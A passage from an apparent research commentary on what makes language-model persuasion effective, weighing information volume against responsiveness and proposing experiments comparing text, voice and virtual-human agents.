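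Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't rule out this alternative. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made people feel less informed, but also less understood (by 6.8 points out of 100). People also found the unconstrained AI more empathetic than the professional fundraisers. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so an AI that makes more claims may also respond more fully to what people have written.

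Some evidence suggests that good listening adds little to persuasion. Human persuaders who reported relying on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive, and another in which political videos had only a small advantage over text. All of these findings involved human speakers, whose behaviour was already realistic, so they can't show whether a clumsy virtual human would become more persuasive by listening well.

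A body could even make a language model less persuasive. Speaking six messages of 294 words at 150 words a minute would take nearly 12 minutes, and the typed conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. To keep to that length, a speaking agent would have to cut much of the information or give the other person little time to talk.

Two comparisons would help to settle the matter. The first would test whether conversation changes people's minds more than the same information alone. Three groups would read the same factual claims, one in an essay, one in replies to their own messages, and one in replies written for someone else. If all three groups changed their minds equally, the information would be enough to explain the change. If the group that received replies to their own messages changed most, responsiveness would matter even without a body.

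The second comparison would test whether a body adds anything to conversation. A language model would write the replies in the same way for all participants, covering a fixed list of claims. Some participants would read the replies at the pace of speech. Others would hear them in the same voice from a blank screen, a virtual human whose nods and glances responded to the participant, or the same virtual human making movements recorded in another conversation. All participants would speak aloud. If the responsive virtual human persuaded people more than the one with recorded movements, that would be evidence that realistic nonverbal behaviour increases persuasion.

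The wording would still vary, because people would say different things, but fixing the claims would remove the largest known difference. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups would take about 390 people per group, far more than most virtual reality laboratories can test. Researchers could instead run the experiment on ordinary screens, where studies of text persuasion already recruit thousands. They should measure opinions again months later and record ratings of the agent separately, since the constrained AI seemed more human but changed fewer minds.
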